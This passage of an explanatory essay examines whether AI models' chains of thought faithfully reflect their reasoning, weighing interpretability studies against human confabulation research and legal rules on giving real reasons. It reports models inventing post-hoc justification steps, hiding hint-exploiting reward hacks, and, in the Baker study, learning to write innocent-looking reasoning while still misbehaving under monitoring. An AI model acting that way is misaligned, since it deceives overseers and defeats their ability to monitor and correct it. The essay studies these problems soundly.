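| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 8.8% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5% | 1.4% |

Basu and Chakraborty call a chain of thought decorative if the model does about as well without it and no single step matters. A decorative chain of thought can still describe the model's reasoning accurately, just as a driver can truthfully say she braked for a cyclist even though saying so didn't stop the car. In one example, GPT-5.4 had to say whether a film review containing the phrase "very, very slow" was positive or negative. It wrote, among other things, that "slow" emphasises a flaw and that the tone is critical. Every one of these sentences could be removed without changing the verdict, but the verdict may still have been negative because of the word "slow".

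Kimi-K2.5 shows a different limit of the method. It solved 96% of the maths problems when it wrote out steps and only 2% when it had to answer directly, so it needed to write something. Yet deleting a sentence changed its answer only 1.4% of the time. Basu and Chakraborty call this scaffolding and conclude that users can't trust the specific steps. But the remaining sentences presumably repeated or implied what was missing, so the model may simply have worked out the deleted step from the others.

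The deletion test also ranks models differently from the hint test. GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in 84.9% of Young's cases, the second-highest rate, although deleting a sentence from its reasoning hardly ever changed its answer. Apparently, a model's written reasoning can reveal outside influences even when the model barely relies on that reasoning.

Basu and Chakraborty think o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 rely on their steps because their developers trained them to reason using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. This may be part of the explanation, but Young lists GPT-OSS-120B as trained with reinforcement learning too, and it behaves quite differently.

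### Following an altered sum through GPT-OSS-20B

All of these tests assume that interfering with a chain of thought reveals how the model uses it when nobody interferes. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger’s CoT*, found evidence against this assumption. They studied three-digit addition in GPT-OSS-20B, a model small enough for researchers to examine its internal computation.

For 111 + 435, the model's chain of thought runs 111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546. The researchers changed the 511 at the start of the second sum to 611. If the model works from the written number, it should write 641 next. Across all the steps tested, the model followed the altered number only 39.3% of the time on average. Even when it only had to copy the final sum, it copied an altered sum only about half the time. Otherwise it gave the original answer, apparently from a source other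 than the written sum.

They then let the model keep writing after the change and labelled 60 of the results by hand:

- In 73.3%, the model pointed out the mistake and corrected it.
- In 3.3%, it carried the mistake through to a wrong answer.
- In 13.3%, it reasoned with the wrong number and then gave the right answer anyway.
- In 10%, it added a step that made the mistake look intentional.

In one example of the last kind, the model was adding 252 and 175, and its working contained a false 500. It subtracted 325, a step the addition doesn't require, and arrived at the correct 427. The subtraction was almost certainly a justification for an answer the model had already computed. The corrections are more ambiguous, because the model may have found the mistake by checking the step, or it may have changed the step because it wouldn't lead to the answer it had already computed.

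Kang and colleagues next recorded how much the model attended to each earlier word in ordinary sums, then forced it to use the same attention pattern while it read an altered sum. The model followed the altered number 73.3% of the time, compared with 21.1% for the same step when its attention could change. As a check, they also forced it to use patterns from other altered sums, and the rate was 14.7%, so fixing the attention can't by itself explain the increase.

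The most likely explanation is that the model detects a number that doesn't fit and stops relying on it, though it may rely on that number in an ordinary chain of thought. A test that alters the text can therefore make a step look irrelevant when it isn't, which is a reason for caution about the findings of Lanham and colleagues and, to a lesser extent, the deletion results.

The 73.3% figure comes from one step of one kind of sum, under conditions that are also artificial, so it doesn't show how often the ordinary chain is faithful. Kang and colleagues conclude that the chain of thought is partly a computation and partly a justification, and that experiments may not be able to determine exactly how much of each. They chose three-digit addition because the model might be able to do it without writing anything, as Claude 3.5 Haiku could with 36 + 59. The model may rely more on its writing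 on problems it can't do without writing.

### Predicting what the model will do next

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne and colleagues measure how much a model's explanation helps someone predict the model's decisions in similar cases. They do this without changing or hiding anything.

Suppose a model answers that a patient probably doesn't have heart disease, and its explanation is that he is young and has normal blood pressure. A second patient has the same record except that he is much older. Somebody who has read the explanation has a reason to expect a different answer for the second patient, while somebody who has seen only the first answer must guess. The researchers then ask the model about the second patient and compare its answer with both people's predictions.

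They summarise many such predictions in a figure called Normalized Simulatability Gain, or NSG:

NSG = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

The denominator is the share of predictions that were wrong without the explanation, so NSG measures how much of the possible improvement the explanation produces. If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the explanation has removed 10 of the 30 percentage points of error, and NSG is about 33%. NSG is 100% if every prediction is correct with the explanation, and negative if the explanation makes predictions worse.

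The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions from seven existing datasets on subjects such as diabetes, income, staff turnover and moral dilemmas. The questions in each pair differed in at most two facts. Five other language models made the predictions.

Explanations from all 18 models made predictions more accurate, by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points. They removed between 11.0% and 36.5% of prediction errors (the NSG). The smallest models' explanations helped least, but beyond a modest size, larger models weren't consistently better.

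Some decisions are unpredictable because the model gives different answers to the same question on different occasions. To see how much this mattered, the researchers had two models answer the same questions repeatedly and calculated the best score any predictor could have achieved. For Qwen3-32B, the best possible score was an NSG of 77.8%. Its explanations scored 35.6%, so they conveyed less than half of what a perfect explanation could have.

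They also tested whether a model's own explanation is better than another model's. They replaced each explanation with one from a model that had given the same answer but belonged to a different family, such as Claude 4.5 instead of GPT-5. NSG fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, it went from 35.9% to 31.7%. The researchers take the drop, which appeared in every family they tested, as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But about nine-tenths of the benefit remained when the explanation came from a model with no access to the first one's reasoning. Self-explanations seem to consist largely of sensible accounts of why anyone might give that answer, which are often right because different models tend to weigh the same facts.

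In 5.8% to 15.1% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong conclusion. The two highest rates were for very small models, and most of the large recent models were between 6% and 9%. In one case, a car could continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and explained that, with equal numbers on both sides, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, which again killed the men.

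That example, which suggests a concealed bias, isn't typical. Across the data on income, explanations misled predictors about equally often whether or not someone's race, sex or age differed between the two cases. In the data on breast cancer, they were 1.83 times as likely to mislead if the two patients differed in whether they had received radiotherapy. The researchers think models mostly have trouble putting their use of technical facts into words. NSG also varied greatly by subject. It was 42.8% for diabetes but only 6.0% for moral dilemmas.

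Like ProPublica's model of COMPAS, an explanation with a high NSG may not describe how the system works. The study also covers only questions with two possible answers, in settings where a model had no obvious incentive to mislead. Still, it is the best evidence so far that models' explanations contain information about their decisions.

### Training for faithfulness

Developers can make some models' explanations more faithful by asking for them more carefully. When Alon and colleagues asked specifically for the true reason and any hint from outside the question, Llama 3.1 8B acknowledged the unauthorised answers in 48.3% of cases, up from 8.6%. The same request did not improve GPT-4o's rate, which went from 26% to 22%. When Basu and Chakraborty told DeepSeek-V3.2 to say why each step was necessary, it wrote more steps, but the share that affected its answer rose only from 14.1% to 15.4%.

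Hase and Potts (2026) proposed Counterfactual Simulation Training, which turns the idea behind NSG into a reward. The model answers a question and writes out its reasoning, and a second model uses that text to predict how the first will answer altered versions of the question. The first model earns a reward when its text helps the second predict correctly. Like Mayne and colleagues, Hase and Potts found that larger models don't necessarily explain themselves more faithfully.

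A model that claims to ignore gender but doesn't could earn this reward by learning either to mention gender or to ignore it. Both would make the explanation accurate, and the second would also make the decisions fairer. A less welcome outcome is that the model learns to forecast its own behaviour without giving reasons. For example, "I would say yes to any patient over 60" might predict the model's answers perfectly without giving a doctor any reason for them.

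Alon and colleagues improved explanations without any training. They calculated which words in the question had contributed most to the model's answer, then increased the model's attention to those words while it wrote its explanation. On one set of common-sense questions, this raised the rate at which Llama 3.1 8B acknowledged a professor's hint from 57.7% to 76.2%. The rate at which it acknowledged an answer in the attached data rose from 3.0% to 35.0%. If they increased the attention too much, the text became repetitive.

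Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, studied the links between steps in a model's reasoning. For each step, they compared the earlier steps it logically needs with the ones the model actually draws on to write it. By this measure, a chain of reasoning is unfaithful if the model writes a step by relying on earlier material that the step doesn't appear to use. They report that additional training reduced this hidden reliance without making the answers less accurate.

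Ordinary training can make explanations less faithful. According to Basu and Chakraborty, Han and colleagues found that rewarding models only for correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points while accuracy held up. Young describes a related result from Chen and colleagues, in which a model that learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for a higher reward mentioned them less than 2% of the time. Neither result is surprising, because rewarding the right answer does not reward an accurate account of how the model reached it. Developers therefore seem able to improve faithfulness, but may not get it unless they train for it.

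### Why harder tasks help

Written reasoning is most likely to follow the derivation when the model can't reach the answer without writing out the steps. A language model produces each piece of text by passing information once through a fixed stack of layers, which limits how many steps it can carry out before writing something. If a calculation needs more steps than that, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. The essay by nostalgebraist describes the text as a bottleneck that all information must pass through between stages. Writing a row of dots instead of words normally doesn't help, which suggests that the words matter and not just the extra time.

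A model that can't multiply 4,831 by 7,269 in one pass might write out four smaller products and add them up. Its answer then has to come from those numbers, so an engineer who finds a mistake in one of them has probably found why the answer is wrong. But the model can add 36 and 59 without writing anything, so any explanation it writes can describe a method it never used.

Kang and colleagues cite research by Emmons and colleagues as evidence that chains of thought influence the answer more on harder tasks. Basu and Chakraborty found something similar with artificial film reviews they wrote. Deleting a sentence from Claude Opus's reasoning changed its verdict 3% of the time when a review contained a single clue, and 35% of the time when the clues conflicted, as in a film with terrible acting and a beautiful story. But on artificial arithmetic problems with several steps, deleting a sentence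 changed the answer only 7% of the time. The influence depends on how hard a task is for the model, which people may not be good at guessing.

Even when a model needs its written reasoning to reach an answer, that reasoning may not accurately describe how the model reached it. Claude 3.5 Haiku's false cosine may well have contributed to its final answer. A model could also in principle hide one reason for an answer in its choice of words while openly giving another. Hard problems usually consist of easy steps, and Kang and colleagues suspect that a model can justify individual steps after the fact even if it needs the chain as a whole.

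One recent study seems to show the opposite. In *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026), researchers removed a single object, such as a backpack, from thousands of photographs and asked eight models questions about the pictures before and after. They tested whether explanations mentioned the object more often when removing it had shifted the model's answer a lot. Explanations given after the answer followed this pattern more closely than reasoning given before it.

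This is good evidence that an explanation can be informative even if it didn't help produce the answer. It is weaker evidence against the point about difficulty, because a model may be able to answer many questions about a photograph without either kind of text. The test also checks only whether the explanation mentions the right object, not whether it describes the object's role correctly.

The advantage of text that a model needs to write to reach its answer may shrink as models improve. Mayne and colleagues expect future models to do more reasoning in a single pass, so fewer of their explanations will affect the answer. Lanham and colleagues found that larger models depended less on their chains of thought, and a problem that needs a page of working today may need none in a few years. People will also give better models harder problems, which may still require writing, but they will keep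 giving them the easier ones too. In September 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor.

### What to expect on different tasks

The most trustworthy explanations are probably chains of thought for long problems that the model can't solve without writing out its reasoning. An engineer looking for the source of a wrong answer can reasonably start from this text if she has the original, not a summary. She can then correct the suspect step and see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, she still can't rule the step out, because the model may not have relied on her correction. GPT-OSS-20B stopped relying on numbers that didn't fit.

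On easy questions, such as a short sum or whether a review is positive, an AI system's explanation may be a good argument for the answer, but there is little reason to assume that it describes how the system reached that answer. People seldom need to know how a system did a short sum. They are more likely to need to know how it reached a decision about a patient or a borrower, which may also be easy for a model, despite mattering a great deal to the person.

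For decisions like these, based on a handful of recorded facts, people can usually learn something about which facts counted from a recent model's explanation. Explanations will also leave out a lot, and the results from Mayne and colleagues suggest that perhaps one in fifteen will mislead people outright about a similar case. Explanations deserve less confidence when they concern a moral choice, or when the model may have deferred to somebody's opinion or its own earlier answer. Models also seem worse at mentioning influences when asked for an explanation afterwards than when writing out their reasoning as they go, at least in tests with hints.

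Liu and colleagues found only a weak and inconsistent relationship between whether a chain of thought was faithful and whether its answer was correct, so a correct answer is little evidence that the explanation is faithful. Unfaithful chains tended to occur when the model was less certain of its answer, so uncertainty may be a more useful warning sign.

None of this is reliable enough for a hospital to accept an individual explanation without checking it. But the hospital could use the explanation to decide what to check. If the explanation for a patient's low ranking is his age, the staff can change the age on a copy of his record and run the model again. They should also change a few facts that the explanation doesn't mention.

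## The standard applied to people, courts and lenders

A hospital can check a model's explanation by running the model again, but it can't check a doctor's explanation this way. If she says she ranked a patient low because of his age, her colleagues will usually take her word for it. Some people therefore object that critics of AI systems hold machines to a standard they don't apply to people. The objection combines a claim about psychology, that people are also bad at reporting their own reasoning, with a claim about fairness, that machines shouldn't be held to a standard people don't meet.

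### How people explain their own choices

Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) describes a study, presented as a consumer survey, in which 52 passers-by judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings arranged in a row. People preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when interviewers asked whether it had influenced them, virtually everyone said no.

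In another of their studies, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name things such as a detergent. On average, the pairs raised the frequency of the answers they hinted at, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. The students remembered nearly all the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. When the researchers asked directly, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably affected their answers. But for some words, far more students claimed to have been influenced than could have been, which suggests that even these students were guessing.

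Nisbett and Wilson also discuss a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier, who asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart for anyone to reach both at once. When people got stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging as he walked around the room. They typically made a pendulum by tying a weight to a cord within 45 seconds of this hint. Slightly less than a third credited the hint, even after persistent questioning. Maier had shown some of them a useless hint first, and all of those people said the useless hint had helped and the real one hadn't.

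Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their reasoning by relying on general beliefs about what causes what, rather than by observing the reasoning itself. These explanations are right when the real cause is conspicuous and plausible. Mayne and colleagues' results suggest that language models' explanations also draw heavily on general knowledge.

Barez and colleagues mention the more extreme case of patients whose surgeons had cut the connection between the two halves of the brain. The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga and a colleague showed a chicken's claw to the half of one patient's brain that controlled speech, and a snowy scene to the other half. The patient pointed to a picture of a chicken with one hand and a picture of a shovel with the other. Asked why, he said that people need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

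The stocking survey can't show which individuals were wrong about themselves, because some people may have had another reason for choosing the pair on the right. Johansson, Hall and colleagues avoided this problem in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005). They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had rejected, then asked why the participant had chosen it.

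Participants noticed the swap at once in only 46 of 354 trials (13%). They detected no more than 26% of swaps in total, including those they mentioned in interviews afterwards. In most of the other trials, people gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. These explanations were about as detailed, emotional and confident as those for real choices. Some cited features that only the substituted face had. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's research digest that the interviews confirmed that people had missed the swap and weren't just afraid to mention it.

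### What critics and later studies found

Nisbett and Wilson wrote that they chose their situations largely because they expected people to be wrong about them. Experiments chosen this way show that people can make such mistakes, but not how often they do. Nisbett and Wilson also wrote that their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, called Nisbett and Wilson's review of earlier research selective and argued that the new data could reflect participants' responses to cues about what the researchers expected.

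The stocking survey is open to other readings too. *Stranger than Fiction*, a philosophical article on everyday confabulation, imagines three shoppers who choose the same pair:

- Sylvia sees the pair as the brightest and chooses it for that reason. She is wrong about the stockings but right about why she chose them.
- Roberto has no idea what influenced him and makes up the story about brightness.
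- Swati thinks the interviewer wants her to justify her choice, so she looks for something good about the stockings and doesn't try to work out what caused it.

Only Roberto tries to report his reasoning and gets it wrong. Sylvia's explanation is faithful but incomplete, because she doesn't know that position may have made the stockings look brighter. Swati has answered a different question. The survey's figures can't show how many of the 52 people resembled each of the three, just as hint tests can't show whether a model invented its argument or was persuaded by it.

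*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes a related criticism, arguing that researchers have confused a decision process with its psychological causes. On this view, Sylvia may know perfectly well how she decided without knowing what made the stockings look bright. That is a fair defence of introspection, but it doesn't help someone who needs to know the hidden cause. A shop that wants to test its stockings fairly has to find out how position affects customers' choices, however well those customers know their own thoughts.

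Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know a good deal about what they are attending to, feeling and planning. *Testing the construct validity of competing measurement approaches to probed mind-wandering reports* points out that sceptics often forget this. If people are wrong about why they did something, it doesn't follow that they are wrong about what they were thinking at the time.

The face experiment also has limits. Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility that confabulation is normal and that truthful reporting needs special evidence, but someone who invents a reason after a secret swap may still give the right one when nobody has tampered with the choice. Even on the swapped trials, some participants described the face they had originally picked, for instance by mentioning a smile when the face in their hand was solemn.

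Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, noted that almost thirty years after Nisbett and Wilson's much-cited article, no research programme was continuing its experiments. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, studied choices between options with several attributes, such as flats that differ in rent, size and location. They calculated how much weight each attribute had in a person's choices and compared this with what the person reported. The average correlation ranged from 0.57 to 0.86 across studies, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Between a third and a half of participants also correctly identified their whole method of choosing, two to three times as many as would be expected from guessing. Participants knew their own weights better than decision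 scientists had predicted.

A student thesis by Farber (2026) found much less self-knowledge. Its 471 participants each made 27 choices between foods that varied in nine attributes. The priorities people stated matched the ones their choices implied in only 12.9% of cases. But 27 choices give only a rough estimate of how much weight someone gives each of nine attributes, so some mismatches may be measurement errors.

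*Self-Interpretability* (2025) applied a similar test to language models. The researchers trained models to choose between options using randomly generated weights for each attribute, then asked the models how much each attribute mattered. They report that the models could describe these weights in quantitative detail.

People and models therefore seem to be good and bad at reporting the same kinds of influ
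ence. Both can do fairly well when the influences are attributes of the options, which anyone might think to mention. Both do badly when the influences seem irrelevant, such as the position of the stockings or the letter of a multiple-choice answer. The objection is right that people often misreport what influenced them, but the experiments don't support the general claim that human explanations are invented.

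### When rationalising is useful

In *Rationalization Is Rational* (2020), the psychologist Fiery Cushman argues that people can benefit from inventing reasons for what they have done. Much of their behaviour comes from habit, instinct or social norms, which can contain useful information even though they did not come from reasoning. A person can use that information in later reasoning by working out which beliefs and desires would have made an action sensible, and then adopting them.

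Suppose a cook salts aubergines before frying them because his grandmother did. A guest asks why, and he says that salt draws out the water and helps them brown. He had never thought about this before, so he made up an explanation that isn't faithful to why he salted them. But it is true, and it gives him the idea of applying the family custom to courgettes too.

The same process can spread a mistake. If a manager habitually rejects applicants with foreign names and explains that they wouldn't fit in, he may come to believe it and treat his existing staff differently. The benefit Cushman describes depends on the habit being good. It also goes mainly to the person who rationalises, since a rejected applicant who is told she wouldn't fit in hasn't learned why the manager rejected her.

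This argument applies only partly to language models. The cook remembers his new belief and uses it next time, but a model's explanation normally has no effect beyond the conversation unless somebody stores it or uses it in training. The explanation may still help the user, as any good argument may, but that is a reason to offer it as a justification.

### The dispute over a double standard

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that people shouldn't demand more transparency from machines than from each other. They point out that human decisions are often opaque too. When someone asks an official to explain a decision, he expects to hear what she believed and wanted to achieve, not what her neurons did. Zerilli and colleagues think explanations at a similar level should be enough from a machine.

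It seems right to expect the same level of detail from people and machines, but an explanation that only gives reasons can still be true or false. "We refused you because of your debts" and "we refused you because of your postal district" are equally simple, yet perhaps only one describes what the model did. Treating people and machines alike therefore doesn't settle whether either should be allowed to give a reason that played no part in the decision.

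In *Algorithmic and human decision making: for a double standard of transparency* (2022), Günther and Kasirzadeh take the opposite position, that some situations call for more transparency from algorithms than from people. Automated transport is one of the areas they discuss. A made-up example shows why this might be so. A self-driving car passes a stop sign with stickers on it, and its explanation is that it mistook the sign for a speed limit. The same explanation from a tired human driver would be enough for most purposes, because people know roughly how tiredness affects attention. But the car's engineers need to know how the stickers misled its vision system, since every car with the same software may make the same mistake.

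This is a good argument for more detailed explanations where many decisions share a fault. It wouldn't apply to every machine, and it could apply to people. If a thousand loan officers follow the same bad training manual, the bank needs to know more than what each officer sincerely believes about her decisions.

### Cross-examination, training and inspection

Barez and colleagues accept that requiring a chain of thought to be faithful seems to set a higher standard than people expect of each other, but they give three reasons for requiring it.

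One reason Barez and colleagues give for holding models to a higher standard is that in critical fields, people can cross-examine a human's claims against direct evidence, such as official documents and licences, but often use chains of thought without any such check. That is how people use models now, and it could change. In some ways, a model is easier to cross-examine. Researchers can give it the same decision again with one fact changed, as Matton and colleagues did with the nurses, but an employer can't make a manager forget the candidates and start afresh. Cross-examination also reveals less about human motives than Barez and colleagues suggest. A lawyer could have questioned the stocking shoppers at length without getting them to admit that position had influenced them. The argument supports checking explanations from both people and models, but it doesn't support a higher standard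 for a model once a hospital checks it.

Barez and colleagues also say that people don't normally train to separate their real thoughts from what they say, while developers can train a model to do this, even by accident. They cite an experiment by Baker and colleagues, who penalised models during training when the models' written reasoning revealed misbehaviour. The models learned to write innocent-looking reasoning while still misbehaving.

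The contrast between people and models is less sharp than it sounds. A manager whose company has lost a discrimination case will learn which reasons are safe to put in a letter, and negotiators practise hiding what they want. But nobody can alter a person's reasoning and speech as directly as developers can alter a model's, or copy the result into thousands of other people. This is a good reason to be more suspicious of a model's explanation, especially if its developers rewarded it for how the reasoning looked, but it doesn't show that a fluent, evasive person should be held to a stricter standard.

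Their remaining reason is that researchers are allowed to examine a model's internal activity, whereas nobody may scan a person's brain whenever they want to know what she was thinking. This access makes a faithful chain of thought a feasible technical goal. This seems the best of the three reasons because it removes an excuse for not checking explanations. People accept an official's word partly because checking it properly would be intolerably intrusive, but a lender can't claim that testing its model would violate the model's privacy.

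Being allowed to inspect a model doesn't guarantee finding the answer, though, and Lindsey and colleagues didn't find it for most of their prompts. It is also mostly the developer who has this access. An applicant refused by a proprietary model can usually no more examine its internals than a loan officer's brain. By this argument, companies and regulators who can inspect a model should therefore meet a higher standard, but only as far as the available methods allow.

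### Agencies that have to stand by their reasons

Courts sometimes require people to give their real reasons, even when a good alternative is available. This also counts against the objection, which assumes that people don't have to.

In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), a company's managers had bought its preferred shares while planning its reorganisation. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which had to approve the plan, found no fraud but refused to let them exchange those shares on the same terms as other shareholders. It said earlier court decisions about managers' duties required this, but the US Supreme Court disagreed. The Commission's lawyers also argued that its experience with reorganisations supported the same result, but the Court wouldn't uphold the order on grounds the Commission hadn't relied on when issuing it.

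The case went back to the Commission, which reached the same result but this time based it on its experience and the aims of the statute. The Court upheld that decision in 1947. The rule didn't protect the managers from losing, but it gave them a decision from the body that Congress had authorised to make it.

The 1943 opinion contrasts this with the review of a lower court. An appeals court can uphold a correct ruling that rests on a bad legal argument, because it has the authority to supply the right one. But a judge can't decide how reorganisations ought to work if Congress has left that to the Commission. This distinction limits the support that Babic and colleagues can draw from appeals.

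*Chenery* prevents officials from defending a decision with reasons they found later, but it doesn't guarantee that the original reasons were sincere. Judges don't normally question officials about how they made up their minds. An agency that acts for political reasons and writes a sound technical explanation at the time will usually win in court. A chain of thought can mislead in the same way, even though a model writes it before the answer.

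The Supreme Court went further in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). Wilbur Ross, the Secretary of Commerce, had decided to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census. He said the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. But the evidence showed that he had wanted the question since he took office, that his staff had looked for another department to request it, and that he had approached the Attorney General himself.

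The Court accepted that Ross had the power to add the question and that the evidence before him could have supported doing so. But it rejected his voting rights explanation by five votes to four because it "seems to have been contrived". It said that requiring officials to give reasons would be pointless if they could invent them. The government then dropped the question.

The majority stressed that the case was unusual. A court won't reject an agency's stated reason just because officials also had other reasons, and it needs strong evidence of bad faith before it investigates their motives. Ross's emails and his staff's approaches to other departments supplied that evidence. Without it, his explanation would probably have survived, even though it would have been no more faithful to his actual reasoning.

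### Employers with a good reason they didn't use

Motives matter more often in American employment law. Most private employers can dismiss someone for almost any reason, but not because of race, sex or age, so the same dismissal can be lawful or unlawful depending on why it happened.

Employers rarely admit to an unlawful reason. In *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973), a company said it had refused to rehire a Black mechanic because he had taken part in an illegal protest against it. The Supreme Court agreed that this would be a lawful reason but held that he must have a chance to show it was a pretext. He could do this by showing that the company had rehired white workers who had done something comparably serious. Researchers make a similar comparison when they change one fact about an applicant and run a model again, although the mechanic could use only cases that already existed.

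An employer can't defeat a discrimination claim with a good reason for the dismissal that it discovered later. In *McKennon v. Nashville Banner* (1995), a newspaper dismissed a 62-year-old secretary, who sued for age discrimination. While preparing for the case, the newspaper learned that she had copied confidential documents, and said it would have dismissed her for that. The Supreme Court assumed that both the discrimination claim and the newspaper's claim were true, and still let her case continue, because the newspaper "could not have been motivated by knowledge it did not have". Her misconduct could reduce what she received, since the newspaper could have dismissed her once it knew.

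This is better than treating the later reason as either decisive or worthless. The documents are relevant to whether she should get her job back, but not to whether the newspaper discriminated against her. Dana's discovery of Omar's lock has a similar role in the case where she ruled against him because of his accent.

### Reasons for refusing credit

According to Shanklin and colleagues, both Regulation B, the main US regulation on adverse action notices, and the purposes of the law behind it require a creditor's stated reasons to reflect the actual basis of the decision. The regulation's official commentary says the reasons must accurately describe the factors "actually considered or scored". A creditor can't just say the applicant fell short of its minimum score.

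If a scoring system refused someone because of the age of his car, the lender's notice has to give that reason, even if he can't see what his car has to do with repaying a loan. The lender can't substitute a factor that sounds more sensible. In the earlier example, where the model used the applicant's postal district, a letter citing his debts would break the rule even though they did exceed the lender's limit.

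The rule doesn't require a creditor to give the whole derivation. The commentary suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, and a creditor doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can cite "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. This leaves room for disputes about which factors were the principal ones, as with the bank's procedure for ranking them.

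Creditors also have to follow the rule when a person makes the decision. The reasons must then relate to factors in the applicant's record that the person actually reviewed. The rule therefore holds people and models to the same standard, although its effects differ. A loan officer can sincerely name the applicant's debts without realising that his address influenced her, and there may be no way to find out whether it did. An examiner who suspects that the address influenced a model can change it and run the model again.

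Babic and colleagues doubt that companies can meet such requirements for very complex systems. A Canadian bill from 2022, which lapsed in 2025, would have required the "reasons or principal factors that led to the prediction", and they say it is far from clear whether anyone could produce these for a large language model. They may be right, but Regulation B makes no exception for a model its owner can't explain. A lender that can't identify the principal reasons can use a simpler model, as Rudin recommends.

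### Automated decisions in the European Union

The GDPR, the EU's main data protection law, treats some automated decisions differently. If a company makes a significant decision about someone without meaningful human involvement, that person can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

A mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment found the customer insufficiently creditworthy. In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their personal data to produce the result. If the system had used something other than the customer's record, it wouldn't be enough to argue that people with that record are generally poor risks.

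The Court also held that a complex formula or a full description of every step isn't good enough, because the customer couldn't understand it. The explanation has to be simpler but still faithful to how the company reached the result. The Court suggested that a company might explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. A company that says its method is a trade secret has to give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

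Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions based on an AI system's output, even if a person has the final say. It covers most of the uses that the Act classes as high-risk in fields such as employment, education and credit. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on someone who thinks it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask the organisation using the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The Article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide this right.

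"Main elements" is less explicit than "actually applied", so a company might argue that a list of good grounds for the decision satisfies it. But the system's role is a matter of fact. If an employer's staff always reject applicants whom the software scores below 50, a rejection letter that describes a careful comparison of candidates misstates the software's role, even if the applicant was poorly qualified.

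### When courts ignore the real reason

In other settings, courts accept a good reason for a decision without asking whether it was the actual reason. In *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), the US Supreme Court upheld a distinction in the regulation of cable television because the Court could think of a reasonable purpose for it. The Court said it made no difference whether Congress had acted for that purpose. Hundreds of legislators may vote for the same law for different reasons, so there may not be a single motive. Voters can also remove legislators whose laws they dislike, but a loan applicant has no such power over a lender.

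Yet when a law or public institution treats men and women differently, the US Supreme Court examines the real purpose because the risk of prejudice is greater. In *United States v. Virginia* (1996), it held that the justification must be genuine and that a state can't invent it in response to a lawsuit. Virginia had defended an all-male military college partly by saying that it added to the variety of education in the state. The Court found no persuasive evidence that Virginia had kept women out for that reason.

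In *Whren v. United States* (1996), plainclothes officers in Washington, D.C. stopped a car for traffic violations and found drugs. The men in the car argued that the violations were a pretext. The Supreme Court unanimously held that, whatever the officers' motives, the stop was reasonable under the Fourth Amendment because they had good grounds to believe the driver had broken traffic laws. It added that people who think the police stopped them because of their race can challenge the stop under the Equal Protection Clause, where motives do matter.

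This gives drivers a right that may be almost impossible to use. Traffic rules are so detailed that an officer who follows a car for long enough can usually find a violation. Like the hospital that could justify choosing either kidney patient, she can justify stopping almost any driver she chooses, and each stop looks proper by itself. Courts accept the stated reason here because they find motives hard to investigate, so their acceptance doesn't show that the motives are harmless.

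When courts and regulators insist on the real grounds for a decision, it is often one that a reviewer cannot simply remake, like the Commission's in *Chenery*, or one where an acceptable reason could hide a forbidden one, as in *McKennon*. Credit rules also serve the applicant's need to correct an error or improve their chances. The original reason matters much less where a reviewer can settle the question independently, as with a point of law on appeal.

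A model that ranks patients or borrowers often has all these features. The hospital or lender uses it because no rule determines the answer. Some grounds for the ranking are forbidden, and the people affected may need to correct their records. The practical obstacles that keep courts from examining the motives of legislators and police officers are also smaller for a model, because a regulator with access to it can test it.
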